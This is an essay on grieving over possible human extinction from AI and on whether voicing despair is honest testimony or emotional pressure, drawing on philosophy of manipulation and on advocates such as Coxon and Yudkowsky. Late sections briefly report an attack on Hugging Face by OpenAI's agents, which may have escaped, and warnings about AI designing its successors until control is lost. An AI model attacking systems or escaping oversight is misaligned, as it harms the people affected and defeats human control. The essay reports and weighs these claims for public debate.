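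*The Need for Mourning* (Franz, 2023) explains that Lear took the joke to be a way of avoiding grief. On his reading, the joke implies that humanity doesn't deserve to be missed, and it lets the people laughing imagine that they are handing out the punishment, when they would be suffering it. It also treats extinction as a kind of justice, although nobody would be left to see it as just or to miss anything. For Lear, mourning is healthy because mourners admit that they loved what is gone, a point that a reviewer in Commonweal also stresses. People who say that humanity was worthless avoid the pain of grief by denying that there is much to lose.

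Lear's book draws on "On Transience", an essay Sigmund Freud wrote during the First World War. Freud describes a summer walk with a young poet who couldn't enjoy the beauty around him because it would all disappear in winter. Freud thought the poet was feeling a foretaste of mourning and recoiling from it. He told the poet that a flower that lasts only one night is no less lovely, which is close to Timmerman's point about the ice.

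Franz objects that Lear reads too much into one woman's remark. Lear heard in it an anxiety about the end of democracy, which she hadn't mentioned. One could go further and doubt that she was refusing to mourn at all. She may have been furious about what people have done to other species, or grieving for those species. It is also literally true that nobody would miss us. Yudkowsky's "tombstone", in his essay on dying with dignity, has the same problem, since nobody would be left to read it. Lear's account works better as a description of one way to avoid grief than as a diagnosis based on a single sentence.

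### Does mourning early concede the loss?

Shortly before a firing squad in Utah executed him in 1915, the songwriter and union organiser Joe Hill sent a telegram asking his comrades not to waste time mourning him. The labour movement shortened this to "Don't mourn, organize". There is a simple case for applying the slogan to AI. Time is short, and mourning in public suggests that the outcome is settled, which helps anyone who wants the public to think superintelligence is inevitable. Lindemann's soldier is also a warning, since his wife had already finished mourning him when he turned out to be alive.

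Joanna Macy, an American activist and scholar of Buddhism, took the opposite view. From the late 1970s she ran workshops for people frightened by nuclear weapons, and she set out the method in *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (1983). She thought most people suppressed their dread for fear of seeming morbid or falling apart, and that this used up energy and left them numb. In a workshop they told each other what they feared, found that others felt the same, and came to see their pain as a sign that they cared about the world. They planned what to do only after this. Macy called the process "despair work", after the "grief work" of the bereaved. She distinguished the two because grief work ends in accepting the loss, and she saw no reason to accept a nuclear war that hadn't happened.

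Her evidence came mostly from people who had chosen to attend, many of them already activists, so it can't show how the same exercises would affect other people. Experiments on hope and despair can test that better than testimonials.

Douglas Crimp, an art critic and AIDS activist in New York, answered the slogan in his 1989 essay "Mourning and Militancy". Many fellow activists distrusted candlelight vigils, which seemed to them passive and sentimental while the government was letting people die. Crimp shared their anger, but he thought some were using it to avoid their own fear, guilt and exhaustion. Gay men were losing friend after friend, as well as a sexual culture they had built. At the funerals, families often hid the cause of death. He ended by asking for both "mourning and militancy". Three years later, activists combined the two when they threw the ashes of people who had died of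 AIDS over the White House fence.

Crimp's example is strong evidence that people can mourn and fight at the same time. But the activists were mourning people who had died while fighting for others who were still alive. Someone mourning human extinction from AI in advance would be mourning the same people they could still save, so the example is weaker evidence about that case.

Much depends on what someone is mourning. A parent who no longer assumes their child will grow old has already lost an easy confidence about the future, and can grieve for that without conceding anything about whether the child will survive. But if they grieve for the child as though she were dead, they have conceded that she won't survive, and Hill's advice is better than Macy's.

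### A terminal diagnosis for everyone

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (Ruby, 2025), a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, describes this grief in more detail than almost anything else written on it. Ruby compares it to having a loved one with a terminal illness and a "smallish number of years to live". No treatment is known to work, although heroic effort might turn up an experimental one. He extends the diagnosis to himself, everyone he loves and everyone they love. He adds that he can't even have the satisfaction of knowing that the things he cares about will continue. Scheffler makes the same point, which Ruby reaches from experience.

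Two things make his loss larger than most people's would be. He had expected technology to let people live for thousands of years, and a speech at his wedding in 2015 looked forward to a time "when the lovers never need to die". He had also recently become a father, and doubted that his daughter would reach adolescence. His wife wrote the baby a letter, which ends:

"At the very least, we can offer you a house filled with love."

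The letter is more careful than the post around it, and a better guide to what a frightened parent can honestly say. Ruby says he has brought his daughter into a world that is "doomed", while his wife writes only that she doesn't know whether they can offer a good world or a lasting one. Everything she promises, such as a good childhood, is in the parents' power and worth having even if the girl lives to ninety.

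The word "terminal" implies that the loss is certain, as mourning language tends to, but Ruby also guesses that there is a 3 or 5 percent chance that things go well. In the comments he says he can't justify being more than 90 to 95 percent sure of doom, but that emotionally, odds of 9 to 1 feel like "that's what's happening". He also admits that he is tempted to raise his estimate, because certainty is easier to live with than doubt.

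Most of Ruby's approach resembles Macy's. He wants to accept his emotions without accepting the situation, and has a tattoo on his wrist to remind him. He divides his efforts between enjoying what is good now and preparing for a future that might still come, and he describes his work as "creating space for miracles".

### Grief at the solstice

Gretta Duleba was a therapist before she joined MIRI. Her Secular Solstice speech, *For every ailment under the sun*, treats grief as something people can do deliberately. They let the pain come, find that it peaks and fades, put it aside for a while and return to it later. Duleba has three children, and says that when she thinks directly about their lives being cut short she can barely breathe, and then she notices that they are still here.

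Her earlier essay, *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), describes the steps she takes to grieve. She pictures the future she had hoped for and reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction. She then pictures the world she now expects, including the few changes that might be a relief, lets the feelings build and subside, drinks some water and gets on with her day. She worked this out herself because the grieving guides she knew were mostly about people who had died. A commenter thought acceptance didn't require any grief and that people could simply say "all's well" and move on.

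The setting of a Solstice helps mourners by giving them company and a time to stop, which someone reading forecasts alone at night doesn't have. Organisers usually dim the lights as the evening goes on, schedule the bleakest speeches near the darkest point, and bring the lights back up for the closing songs.

The nursery rhyme at the centre of the speech is more of a problem. It advises people to look for a remedy if there is one, and otherwise to "never mind it". Duleba puts extinction mostly among the things an individual can't control, and gives her listeners permission to work on something else. That is sensible advice for one anxious person, but no individual controls a war or an election either, and if everybody treated AI as beyond their control, nobody would be left to press for a treaty. She leaves room for such work by saying that those who can be useful should go ahead.

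### Whimsy and surrender

The 2026 essay *Dying with Whimsy* borrows its title from Yudkowsky's slogan, but its author does not share his forecast. The author expects AI to transform everything within one to four years and puts the odds of extinction at 50:50, calling estimates below 10 percent or above 90 percent overconfident. The essay advises people who feel doomed to "just get over it", do whatever useful work they can, and then sing karaoke and wear the cat ears they always wanted to wear.

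Most of this advice would also suit someone who will live another fifty years, so it is safe to follow when the odds of survival are even. The author warns against taking physical risks, in case things turn out fine. Spending one's savings, however, is harder to undo. The title is stronger than the essay's argument, because people with a 50 percent chance of survival aren't yet dying. A commenter worried that such emotional advice makes doom sound nearly certain, and thought it better to prepare for an uncertain future while staying motivated to prevent disaster.

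*Embracing Apocalypse* (Rushkoff, 2026) goes further towards giving up than any of the others. Douglas Rushkoff, who writes about technology and society, published the essay on 1 September, a week before Coxon left Anthropic. It is about the collapse of civilisation in general and never names AI. He describes missing a talk on averting apocalypse to sit with a dying relative, and resenting it until he took her hand and felt that his presence was helping her. He now wants people to act as "death doulas", who comfort the dying, for a civilisation he believes is bound to collapse. They would check on elderly neighbours, look after their children and buy less.

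Rushkoff defends surrender partly by what it might achieve. A nurse told his father that accepting hospice care didn't mean he had to die, and Rushkoff thinks a society of carers might likewise avoid some of the disasters it has stopped fighting. "It couldn't hurt," he writes. But it could hurt if the people who stopped fighting were the ones who might have prevented a disaster. When he sat with his relative, her antibiotics had already failed, and he doesn't show that every remedy for the world has failed too. His comfort also depends on survivors, because he wants people to help a kinder civilisation emerge from the old one, and human extinction would leave nobody to do that.

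### Five stages of disagreement

Other writers use grief to explain their opponents. In 1969 the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described five stages in people facing death: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, the philosopher of technology Bratton applies these stages to opinions about AI. He says people who call AI mere statistics are in denial, those who want to regulate it are bargaining, and those who expect extinction are depressed. He thinks they are all grieving for the belief that human intelligence is unique.

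That describes Hofstadter fairly well, but not Ruby, who is afraid that his daughter will die. Bratton says he is offering a typology and not a diagnosis, and he grants that each stage contains some insight. Yet he introduces each one with a list of "symptomatic statements". Calling "AI may cause extinction" a symptom invites readers to ask what is wrong with the person who said it rather than whether it is true. Bratton suggests that the belief appeals to people in the industry because it makes them important, but they could believe it for that reason and still be right.

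The scheme can also classify any reply as a stage of grief. A critic who disputes it can be said to be in denial, and one who proposes a compromise to be bargaining. Bratton exempts himself by adding a sixth position, "non-grief", and ends by saying that he does not feel grief, but an opponent could call that denial too. Kübler-Ross's patients were at least reacting to an illness that their doctors had found, whereas people still disagree about whether AI threatens humanity with extinction. Bratton is more convincing when he argues that Oxford researchers set out to study unlikely catastrophes and that people then began to talk about these as inevitable, because readers can check this claim against what the researchers wrote.

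### When grief fits

Timmerman argues that people can rightly lament an outcome when it is much worse than they had good reason to expect, even if it leaves nobody worse off. If we learned that a distant planet, which everyone expected to fill with happy creatures, would fall into a black hole before any of them existed, some sadness would be fitting, though there would be no victim. Whether lament is fitting depends on how far the outcome falls short of a justified expectation and, for one's own life, on how central the lost hope was to the person one had become.

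A commenter asked Ruby whether, if extinction was always the likely result of building AI, the wonderful future was only ever "a mirage". Ruby answered that people can have good reason to hope for something that was never going to happen. On Timmerman's test he is right, and the grief is fitting, provided the hope was reasonable. Most people had good reason to expect their children to grow up. They always had much less reason to expect to live for thousands of years, so losing that prospect justifies less grief, however much it hurts.

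Timmerman writes about outcomes that are certain. If his test extends to probabilities, someone whose confidence that humanity will survive the century falls from 99 percent to 90 percent has lost 9 percentage points of a good future, and someone whose confidence falls from 99 percent to 5 percent has lost 94. The first person has plenty of reason to be afraid and angry, and some reason to mourn their old sense of safety, but little reason to mourn humanity. The second has reason to mourn humanity if the 5 percent is justified. No exact threshold separates the two cases. Parents whose child has a 10 percent chance of dying are usually frightened, and at 90 percent many have begun to grieve.

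Those same parents may sign the child up for a drug trial. Hope needs only a real possibility, so it can last alongside grief for years, as it does in Ruby's post. It is hard to keep hoping through the last part of mourning, when people let go of what they loved and arrange their lives without it. Anyone who grieves for humanity while it is still alive has good reason to stop before that point.

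## Is voicing despair testimony or pressure?

People can have good reason to grieve for humanity and still do wrong in how they express that grief to others. Listeners may come to share an advocate's despair, or adopt the belief behind it, without weighing any reasons. An advocate who relies on this is using emotional pressure, a form of manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and how suspect it looks to voice despair depends on which account is right.

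### Bypassing, tricking and pressing

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), reviews the main accounts of manipulation. One is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning altogether, as people once imagined subliminal advertising could. Hardly anything an advocate says about AI would count as manipulation by that definition, because anyone who reads "we are all going to die" can see that somebody wants to influence them, and can stop and think about it.

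Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely, as "hidden influence" that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. That would cover an advocate who tells a sad story so that listeners raise their estimate of the odds of extinction without realising that the story contained no evidence. But it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people do notice. Widening the definition to every non-rational influence would make it too broad, because it would then include graphic warnings about smoking, and even asking someone to imagine how another person feels. Some appeals to emotion are clearly fine, and we can't identify them by asking whether they bypass reason.

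Noggle's own 1996 paper gives a better account. Noggle holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to whatever matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous of a faithful wife. By this account, an advocate who thinks extinction is 10 percent likely, but weeps as though it were certain to make the audience despair, is tricking them into an emotion that doesn't suit the situation as the advocate sees it.

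An advocate who sincerely puts the figure at 99 percent is a harder case. Noggle and Claudia Mills hold that manipulators must believe that what they are offering is faulty, so this advocate may be badly wrong but isn't manipulating anyone. Others, including Jason Hanna, judge by whether the emotion really is faulty, whatever the speaker thinks. Hanna's standard is useful to listeners, who can end up with an unwarranted emotion even when the speaker is sincere, but it seems too harsh on speakers because it would count many honest mistakes as manipulation. Keith Dowding, a political theorist, says people trying to persuade fellow citizens shouldn't appeal to emotions they don't share, a rule that sincere despair easily meets.

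Some people manipulate others openly and without deceiving them. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it because refusing would be awkward. This is pressure in a narrow sense, between persuasion and coercion. An advocate can exert it by grieving in front of friends who would feel cruel asking how she reached her estimates. They keep quiet even if she doesn't want them to feel that way.

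In 2025 Noggle proposed that tricks and pressure both work by getting people to make mistakes. A trick gives them a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. Someone who thinks the risk is 5 percent makes the second kind of mistake if they sign a statement calling extinction nearly certain because a distraught friend asks. Shlomo Cohen doubts that all pressure works like this, and thinks much manipulation is harmless, such as putting a nervous guest at ease.

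### Giving one's word

If despair is testimony, it offers listeners a reason to believe something. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argued that this reason differs from ordinary evidence because the speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what he says. A man who walks to the fridge gives his guests evidence that there is beer in it. If he tells them there is beer, he also gives them his word, and they can complain to him if there is none.

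Moran argues that a speaker's words are more than evidence. A detective who finds a cigarette butt in an ashtray stops trusting it once he learns that somebody left it there to make him believe something. Speakers always mean to influence what we believe, so if their words were only evidence, we ought to distrust all of them. Peter Graham, reviewing Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, replies that it depends on why somebody left the butt there, since a person might leave a trail to help the detective. Graham seems right, and so an advocate's distress isn't worthless as evidence just because she decided to let an audience see it.

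Graham also explains Moran's two kinds of sincerity, which are believing what you say and having the good reasons for it that you imply you have. A clever lawyer may have excellent arguments for a client's innocence without believing in it. An advocate in despair may be completely convinced but have few good reasons to offer.

An advocate who says "I am in despair" is reporting her own state of mind, which nobody knows better than she does. If she says "everyone is going to die", she is making a claim about the world and owes her listeners reasons. Much of the trouble starts when listeners hear the first statement and come to believe the second.

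Listeners' right to complain if a forecast proves false is worth little when the forecast is of extinction, because nobody can ever say that a forecast without a date has failed. They can complain only about the reasons given for it, so an advocate who gives none has taken on very little responsibility.

### What an expert's tears are evidence of

Suppose an expert says that the risk of extinction is 10 percent. A listener would accept her judgement, but thinks there is an even chance that she is exaggerating and privately puts it at 1 percent. The listener should then settle on 5.5 percent. Now the expert breaks down. If she is four times as likely to do so when she means what she says, the listener should become 80 percent sure that she means it, and move to 8.2 percent. Tears that removed all doubt would take the listener to 10 percent and no further. Her grief is good evidence of what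 she believes, but once the listener knows that, it adds nothing about whether AI will kill anyone:

P(extinction | her belief and her grief) = P(extinction | her belief)

The equation assumes that she grieves because of what she believes. Philosophers disagree about whether an emotion can also support a belief. Sceptics point out that we can always ask why somebody feels as they do, and that an emotion would be justifying itself if it supported the judgement it was based on. Jonathan Mitchell answers them in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* by comparing emotions to perceptions. But the dispute is about judgements of value, so even if Mitchell is right, grief could help someone see how terrible extinction would be without showing them how likely it is.

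Expert unease may be an exception. An experienced nurse can feel uneasy about a patient before she can say what is wrong, and her colleagues are wise to listen because she has seen hundreds of patients and learned what happened to them. Nobody has that kind of experience with human extinction, so a researcher's unease about a particular model, after months of working with it, deserves more weight than the same researcher's dread about extinction.

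Listeners also have to work out whether the grief is real. *Expression, testimony, and other minds* argues that if telling is a kind of assurance, we can learn what people feel from what they tell us only because we already know something about feelings from how people behave. A lecture audience can see the speaker's face and hear her voice, but someone reading a post on X has only the words, and so has few ways to tell whether the fear is real or feigned.

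People also hear the same assurance differently depending on what they already think of the speaker. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, a reply to Moran, mentions the Louisiana "lawyer dog" case, in which a suspect asked the police for "a lawyer, dog" and a judge decided that he hadn't clearly asked for a lawyer. A man who builds AI and says he is frightened of it may strike one listener as an honest insider and another as a salesman.

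### Reasons to let the fear show

An advocate who hides their terror can mislead people without saying anything false. Airline passengers in bad turbulence look at the cabin crew, and if the crew seem relaxed, they assume the plane is safe. The public may judge AI researchers in much the same way. That is why Coxon complained that executives phrase things "to sound sensible" in the press while they admit their fear in private. Listeners also discount warnings when the speaker has nothing to lose by giving them, and a proud scientist who admits to being frightened or sorry usually suffers some embarrassment.

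Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice, but she thinks it is also a vice to go to the opposite extreme and fail to offer useful advice or stop a drunk friend from driving home. If Noggle is right that emotions should suit the situation, then someone who feels nothing about a real 10 percent chance of extinction also has the wrong emotion, and an advocate who ends their indifference isn't tricking them.

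But a calm voice doesn't always make a danger sound small. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god", according to Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Hinton didn't need tears because he had a number, a Nobel prize and a question from a journalist who took him seriously, but less famous advocates can't rely on the same advantages.

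### Reasons to distrust it

A prediction is hard to dispute when it is voiced as despair. If a father says that his daughter will not live to grow up, a listener who thinks he has overestimated the odds must either let the claim pass or seem to tell him that he is wrong to be upset. Most decent people let it pass. Their silence can do harm even if they aren't convinced, since each person in the room may take the others' silence for agreement.

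No one can check how bad another person feels. An advocate can support a probability with arguments and a timeline with data, but when the advocate says "I haven't slept since I saw the results," an outsider can only judge the speaker's character.

People also pick up feelings from each other, as Hinton partly did from Christiano, so five frightened researchers may not have reached their conclusion independently. This is harmless if each has also checked the reasons, but otherwise the group's fear can grow without any new evidence.

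The most serious danger is that grief replaces argument. When an advocate moves an audience to tears, both may feel that he has made his case. The only safeguard is to ask what argument would be left if he had spoken without emotion.

### Five questions

These accounts suggest a rough test for any advocate who voices despair or fear.

| Question | Where it comes from | What a bad answer suggests |
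|---|---|---|
| Is the feeling real? | Dowding on emotions the persuader doesn't share | Deceit |
| Does it fit the odds the speaker states? | Noggle on emotions that suit the situation | Exaggeration, or odds the speaker won't admit to |
| Does the speaker give reasons that others can check? | Moran on having the justification | Feeling in place of argument |
| Can listeners disagree without paying for it? | Faden, Beauchamp and King on the upset doctor | Pressure in the narrow sense |
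| Did the speaker choose the display for its effect? | Hidden influence, and Moran's cigarette butt | Often nothing at all |

Faking a feeling condemns the speaker, whatever the answers to the other questions. Choosing a display for its effect is much less damning, since anybody who prepares a speech does it. The test is whether the display would still affect listeners who knew it had been chosen. A widow who brings her husband's photograph to a hearing on road safety loses nothing when people learn that she planned it, but if she hired an actor to cry in the back row, the crying would lose its effect once people found out.

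Speakers can also manipulate people without planning to. Baron thinks it is enough that they want to get their way and are reckless about how they do it. In one of Kate Manne's examples, a woman gives lavish presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and that seems to be why she gives them, though she never consciously intends it. Similarly, an advocate might weep sincerely at every meeting and never consider whether her tears are why her colleagues have stopped disagreeing with her.

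Manipulation isn't always wrong, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most philosophers would let an interrogator manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. An advocate who believes that everybody is about to die has a weaker case for manipulation, though he could think he is in the same position. He may have misjudged the danger, whereas the interrogator knows there is a bomb. He is also addressing people who have done nothing wrong, not a terrorist with no right to keep a secret, and he needs their good judgement to escape the danger. Yudkowsky, who forbids lying even in a hopeless cause, would presumably agree.

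### The essay of 2022

Yudkowsky's despair was real, and his colleague Rob Bensinger confirmed that the essay stated Yudkowsky's actual views. Yudkowsky said that humanity's chance of survival rounds to zero. Anyone who believes that is entitled to mourn, though few other experts think the estimate is justified.

He does worse at giving reasons. Until *AGI Ruin* came out two months later, readers who didn't already accept the essay's premise got the despair and very little of the argument. Regular readers of the forum knew his views from years of his earlier writing, so for them the essay was closer to advice.

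Readers were free to disagree, as AI_WAIFU's blunt reply shows. Disagreeing may have been harder for people whose own research he had dismissed, since it meant disputing a founder of their field about whether their work was worth doing.

In "Death with Dignity," Yudkowsky chose the language of dignity for its effect, but he said so at length and explained how it was supposed to help, so the influence wasn't hidden. His advice to do one's wailing in private is more awkward, because advocates who follow it will look calmer in public than they are. Only the April Fool's joke comes close to trickery. On balance, the essay is honest testimony about Yudkowsky's state of mind, but it was poor testimony about the world until he gave his reasons.

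### Coxon's thread

Coxon's seven posts contain less despair than their reputation suggests. In the sixth he wrote, "I am optimistic about the potential for coordination", and argued that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more likely. Most of the fear in the thread is other people's. He gave no odds, so nobody can say whether the tone fits them. The closest he came was claiming that no other human activity "poses this level of danger", which someone could believe whether they put the risk from AI at 2 percent or 90 percent.

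Critics focused on Coxon's lack of specifics. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he offered no proof of specific negligence that anyone could correct, and predicted that the result would be "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, since he revealed nothing that wasn't already public. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quoted both of them and asked for emails, screenshots and the names of leaders who should step down.

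They are right that Coxon wrote "neither company is acting responsibly" without documenting it. But his main complaint was that the companies are racing towards something they consider deadly, and they admit to most of that themselves, so asking for leaked emails misses the point. He was not mainly alleging secret misconduct, and he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, so he presumably had no screenshots of it doing so. It is fairer to ask for proof of what he said executives fear in private, because that claim was new and he had only four months to hear it at Anthropic.

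Forlini also wrote that he suggested no legislation and didn't say what to do. This is partly unfair to himself, since he mentioned agreements between companies to slow down, and perhaps "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". But he didn't say who should impose the ban or what it would cover, and frightened readers outside the industry learned nothing about what they could do. Forlini thinks his vagueness may at least have helped other researchers speak up, since they needn't feel obliged to bring proof.

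Coxon put some pressure on his former colleagues by asking whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway. Nobody can comfortably answer yes to either question. But this may not be manipulation. Noggle observes that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan is perhaps not manipulative at all. Whether Coxon was manipulative therefore depends on whether the researchers were doing wrong, which is what he and they disagree about. Ordinary readers faced no such pressure and could scroll past.

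Coxon clearly planned the launch with the press. paddo defends this as what anyone leaving with a message does, and notes that Amodei's essay a few days later also had a coordinated launch. The plan also passes the test of disclosure, because sceptics learned of the timing within days and this gave nobody a reason to doubt what Coxon's colleagues had confirmed.

### A company that warns and keeps building

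In June, three months before Coxon left, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, about the prospect of AI that designs its own successors. They warned that the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next "until we lose control of them". They wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and that they expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported this as urging an industry-wide pause, which is much stronger than what they wrote. She also noted that the company was worth almost $1 trillion and was about to go public.

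A company can't grieve, so whether the feeling is real is a question about its authors and staff. Clark had already told a conference that he was deeply afraid. The nearest thing to despair in the document comes from an unnamed employee, who "can't help but think nothing I do matters" on days when everything works well, and who was mourning the value of their own work rather than humanity.

Favaro and Clark give unusually good reasons for parts of their warning, but not for all of it. They reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though they said this "almost certainly" overstated the real gain in productivity. They also described a recurring test in which a model tries to speed up code for training a small AI. The average speedup rose from about 3 times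 in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Outsiders can't check the internal figures directly, but they can see how Anthropic measured them. Favaro and Clark give no data or odds for the frightening part, losing control, and a reader impressed by the charts may not notice the gap.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, called the document the last straw. In *Dear AI Companies*, he asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious car makers exist. He calls such publicity "doom trolling" and argues that if the companies believe their warnings, the only moral response is to stop at once and try to stop everybody else. If they don't, he writes, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders.

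The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, which Anthropic claims for itself. Its leaders may believe that the danger is real and that stopping alone would hardly reduce it. Ford can end the danger from its own trucks by recalling them, whatever its rivals do, but if one AI company stops, another can still build the system that kills everyone. This reasoning is consistent, but it is also very convenient for people who would lose a fortune by stopping. Favaro and Clark concede that a company could pause alone immediately, and say only that this would accomplish "much less" than a joint pause.

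Newport would like AI companies to explain what their products are good for and affirm that they don't intend any existential damage. Anthropic could say this truthfully, since nobody there intends such damage, but the public would be left thinking that the staff aren't worried. One of Newport's readers compared the companies with oil firms in the 1970s, which knew their business posed grave risks and hid them. If a company is going to carry on either way, it is better for it to warn people, because they can at least act on the warning.

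After Coxon's thread, Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, went further and accused the company's researchers of declaring no interest in stopping. The posts he quotes from Hubinger and Marks contain no such declaration. But the word "threatened" in the title has some basis. A weather forecaster who predicts a hurricane is warning people, because she can't cause one. When the person predicting a disaster is also building something that may cause it, part of the prediction is about their own future conduct, and listeners can reasonably hear a threat in it. If the disaster came, listeners could blame the company for causing it, which is a much more serious complaint than that a forecast was wrong.

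A corporate warning puts the most pressure on listeners when they can't opt out of the danger it describes. Citizens may think Anthropic is mistaken about the danger, but they can't opt out of it, because the company has told them it will carry on until its rivals agree to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that such warnings get the company accused of hype and "doomerism", and says it has tried to put prudence ahead of profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. That view is the opposite of despair, and it suits a company that wants people to believe it builds carefully.

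Dave Karpf, who often dissects manifestos by technology executives, raises the more useful objection. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The answer doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere, because a man can be honestly frightened of what he is building and still be the wrong person to decide how fast to build it.

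### Whose story is it?

Other critics think the whole subject serves the industry. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, says apocalyptic announcements are "based on literally nothing" and terrorise the public, and calls them a tested way to build market hype and steer regulation. When she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon, many anxious people messaged her, and some couldn't see what an industry gains by saying it is working towards human extinction.

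An AI company may gain something by warning that its product could overpower humanity. Investors may conclude that the product is at least powerful, and strict rules can keep smaller rivals out. But a company that frightens the public also risks a ban, and a motive for giving a warning doesn't make the warning false. Many researchers with nothing to sell take the arguments that AI could cause extinction seriously, though those arguments may not be strong enough to support the odds that some advocates give.

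The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He says it has encouraged the myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and he thinks journalists ask too little about where the claims come from. But Ball himself traces the warnings to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company, so the industry may have spread the story but didn't invent it. Ball makes a stronger point when he objects to the assumption that those who make the technology must know best. People who train AI models know a great deal about how the models behave, which gives them some authority on whether the models are hard to control, but much less on whether governments would react in time.

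Ball thinks the real answer to these claims lies in how the industry has framed them rather than in the probabilities. That can't be enough on its own, because a 10 percent chance of extinction would still be 10 percent even if the people who first said so were self-serving.

*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) is a reading list for people frightened by the September warnings. It calls the talk of apocalypse "ultimately the narrative of Big Tech". It also quotes Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which describes those who fear AI and those who promote it as two sides of one coin. Both sides, they say, believe that AI is inevitable, will be autonomous and powerful, and will be good for us if we handle it well.

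The comparison works for some company leaders, who hold all of these beliefs, but not for Yudkowsky, who wants an international treaty because he thinks people can choose not to build superintelligence. Bender and Hanna also call the evidence for the feared scenarios thin or even nonexistent. There could hardly be evidence for extinction itself in advance, but there is now some for the steps on the way to it, such as this summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. However, an article recommended in the reading list disputes that the models really escaped.

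The critics also appeal to emotion. Newport tells his readers, "All of this should make you angry." Bender and colleagues describe their podcast as applying "ridicule as praxis" to ideas about human-level AI. Newport's anger does fairly well on the five questions, because he explains in detail which AI systems he objects to and why. Ridicule does worse, because a listener who is half persuaded that AI is dangerous will find it embarrassing to say so after hearing people they admire laugh at the idea. A grieving friend can exert the same kind of pressure in the opposite direction.

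### What the shares and the colleagues show

Coxon's defenders can answer the charge that the fear is a sales technique by pointing to the Anthropic shares he gave up and the colleagues who backed him. Forlini thinks giving up the shares protects Coxon from the criticism that he stood to profit from the flotation, though he still owns OpenAI shares. But giving them up shows only that he was sincere, and people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

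His colleagues Hubinger and Marks are excellent witnesses to his claim about what the people building AI believe, because they are among those people and were describing their own beliefs. On whether AI really could kill everyone, they can offer only an informed opinion. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not go as far as they did but called for "extreme caution".

The replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton are also not independent. All three work for the same company, know the same arguments and presumably discuss them with each other. Zvi Mowshowitz called their replies a preference cascade, in which people who already hold a view in private admit to it once they see others doing so. Fear spreading from person to person would look much the same from outside, with one post followed by a rush of agreement. Earlier statements can help distinguish the two. Amodei's earlier estimate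 and July's open letter suggest that people already held the belief in September, but they don't show how many of them had worked through the reasons themselves.

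## Does despair move people to act or to give up?

Most advocates who voice fear or despair want their listeners to act. Coxon asked researchers to speak up, and Yudkowsky asked people to keep working even though he expected them to fail. Critics answer that talk of doom makes people give up. Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, first about subjects such as tooth decay and smoking and later about climate change, and their results don't support either side very well.

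### Threat first, then efficacy

The standard account of how frightening messages work is the extended parallel process model. The communication researcher Kim Witte introduced it in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, partly to explain why some of these messages fail. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements that listeners make one after the other.

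People first judge how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they do nothing. In 1988 American officials urged most households to test for radon, a gas that seeps into homes and causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and the problem was easy to fix, but few people tested because they didn't feel they were in danger.

If the threat seems serious, listeners consider whether the recommended remedy works, which Witte calls response efficacy, and whether they could carry it out themselves, which she calls self-efficacy. If the message doesn't address these questions, they rely on what they already believe. People who are satisfied on both points try to control the danger, for instance by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. Those who aren't try to control their fear instead, by avoiding thoughts of cancer, playing down the risk, or deciding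 that somebody is trying to manipulate them. Witte also counts angry protest as a way of controlling fear.

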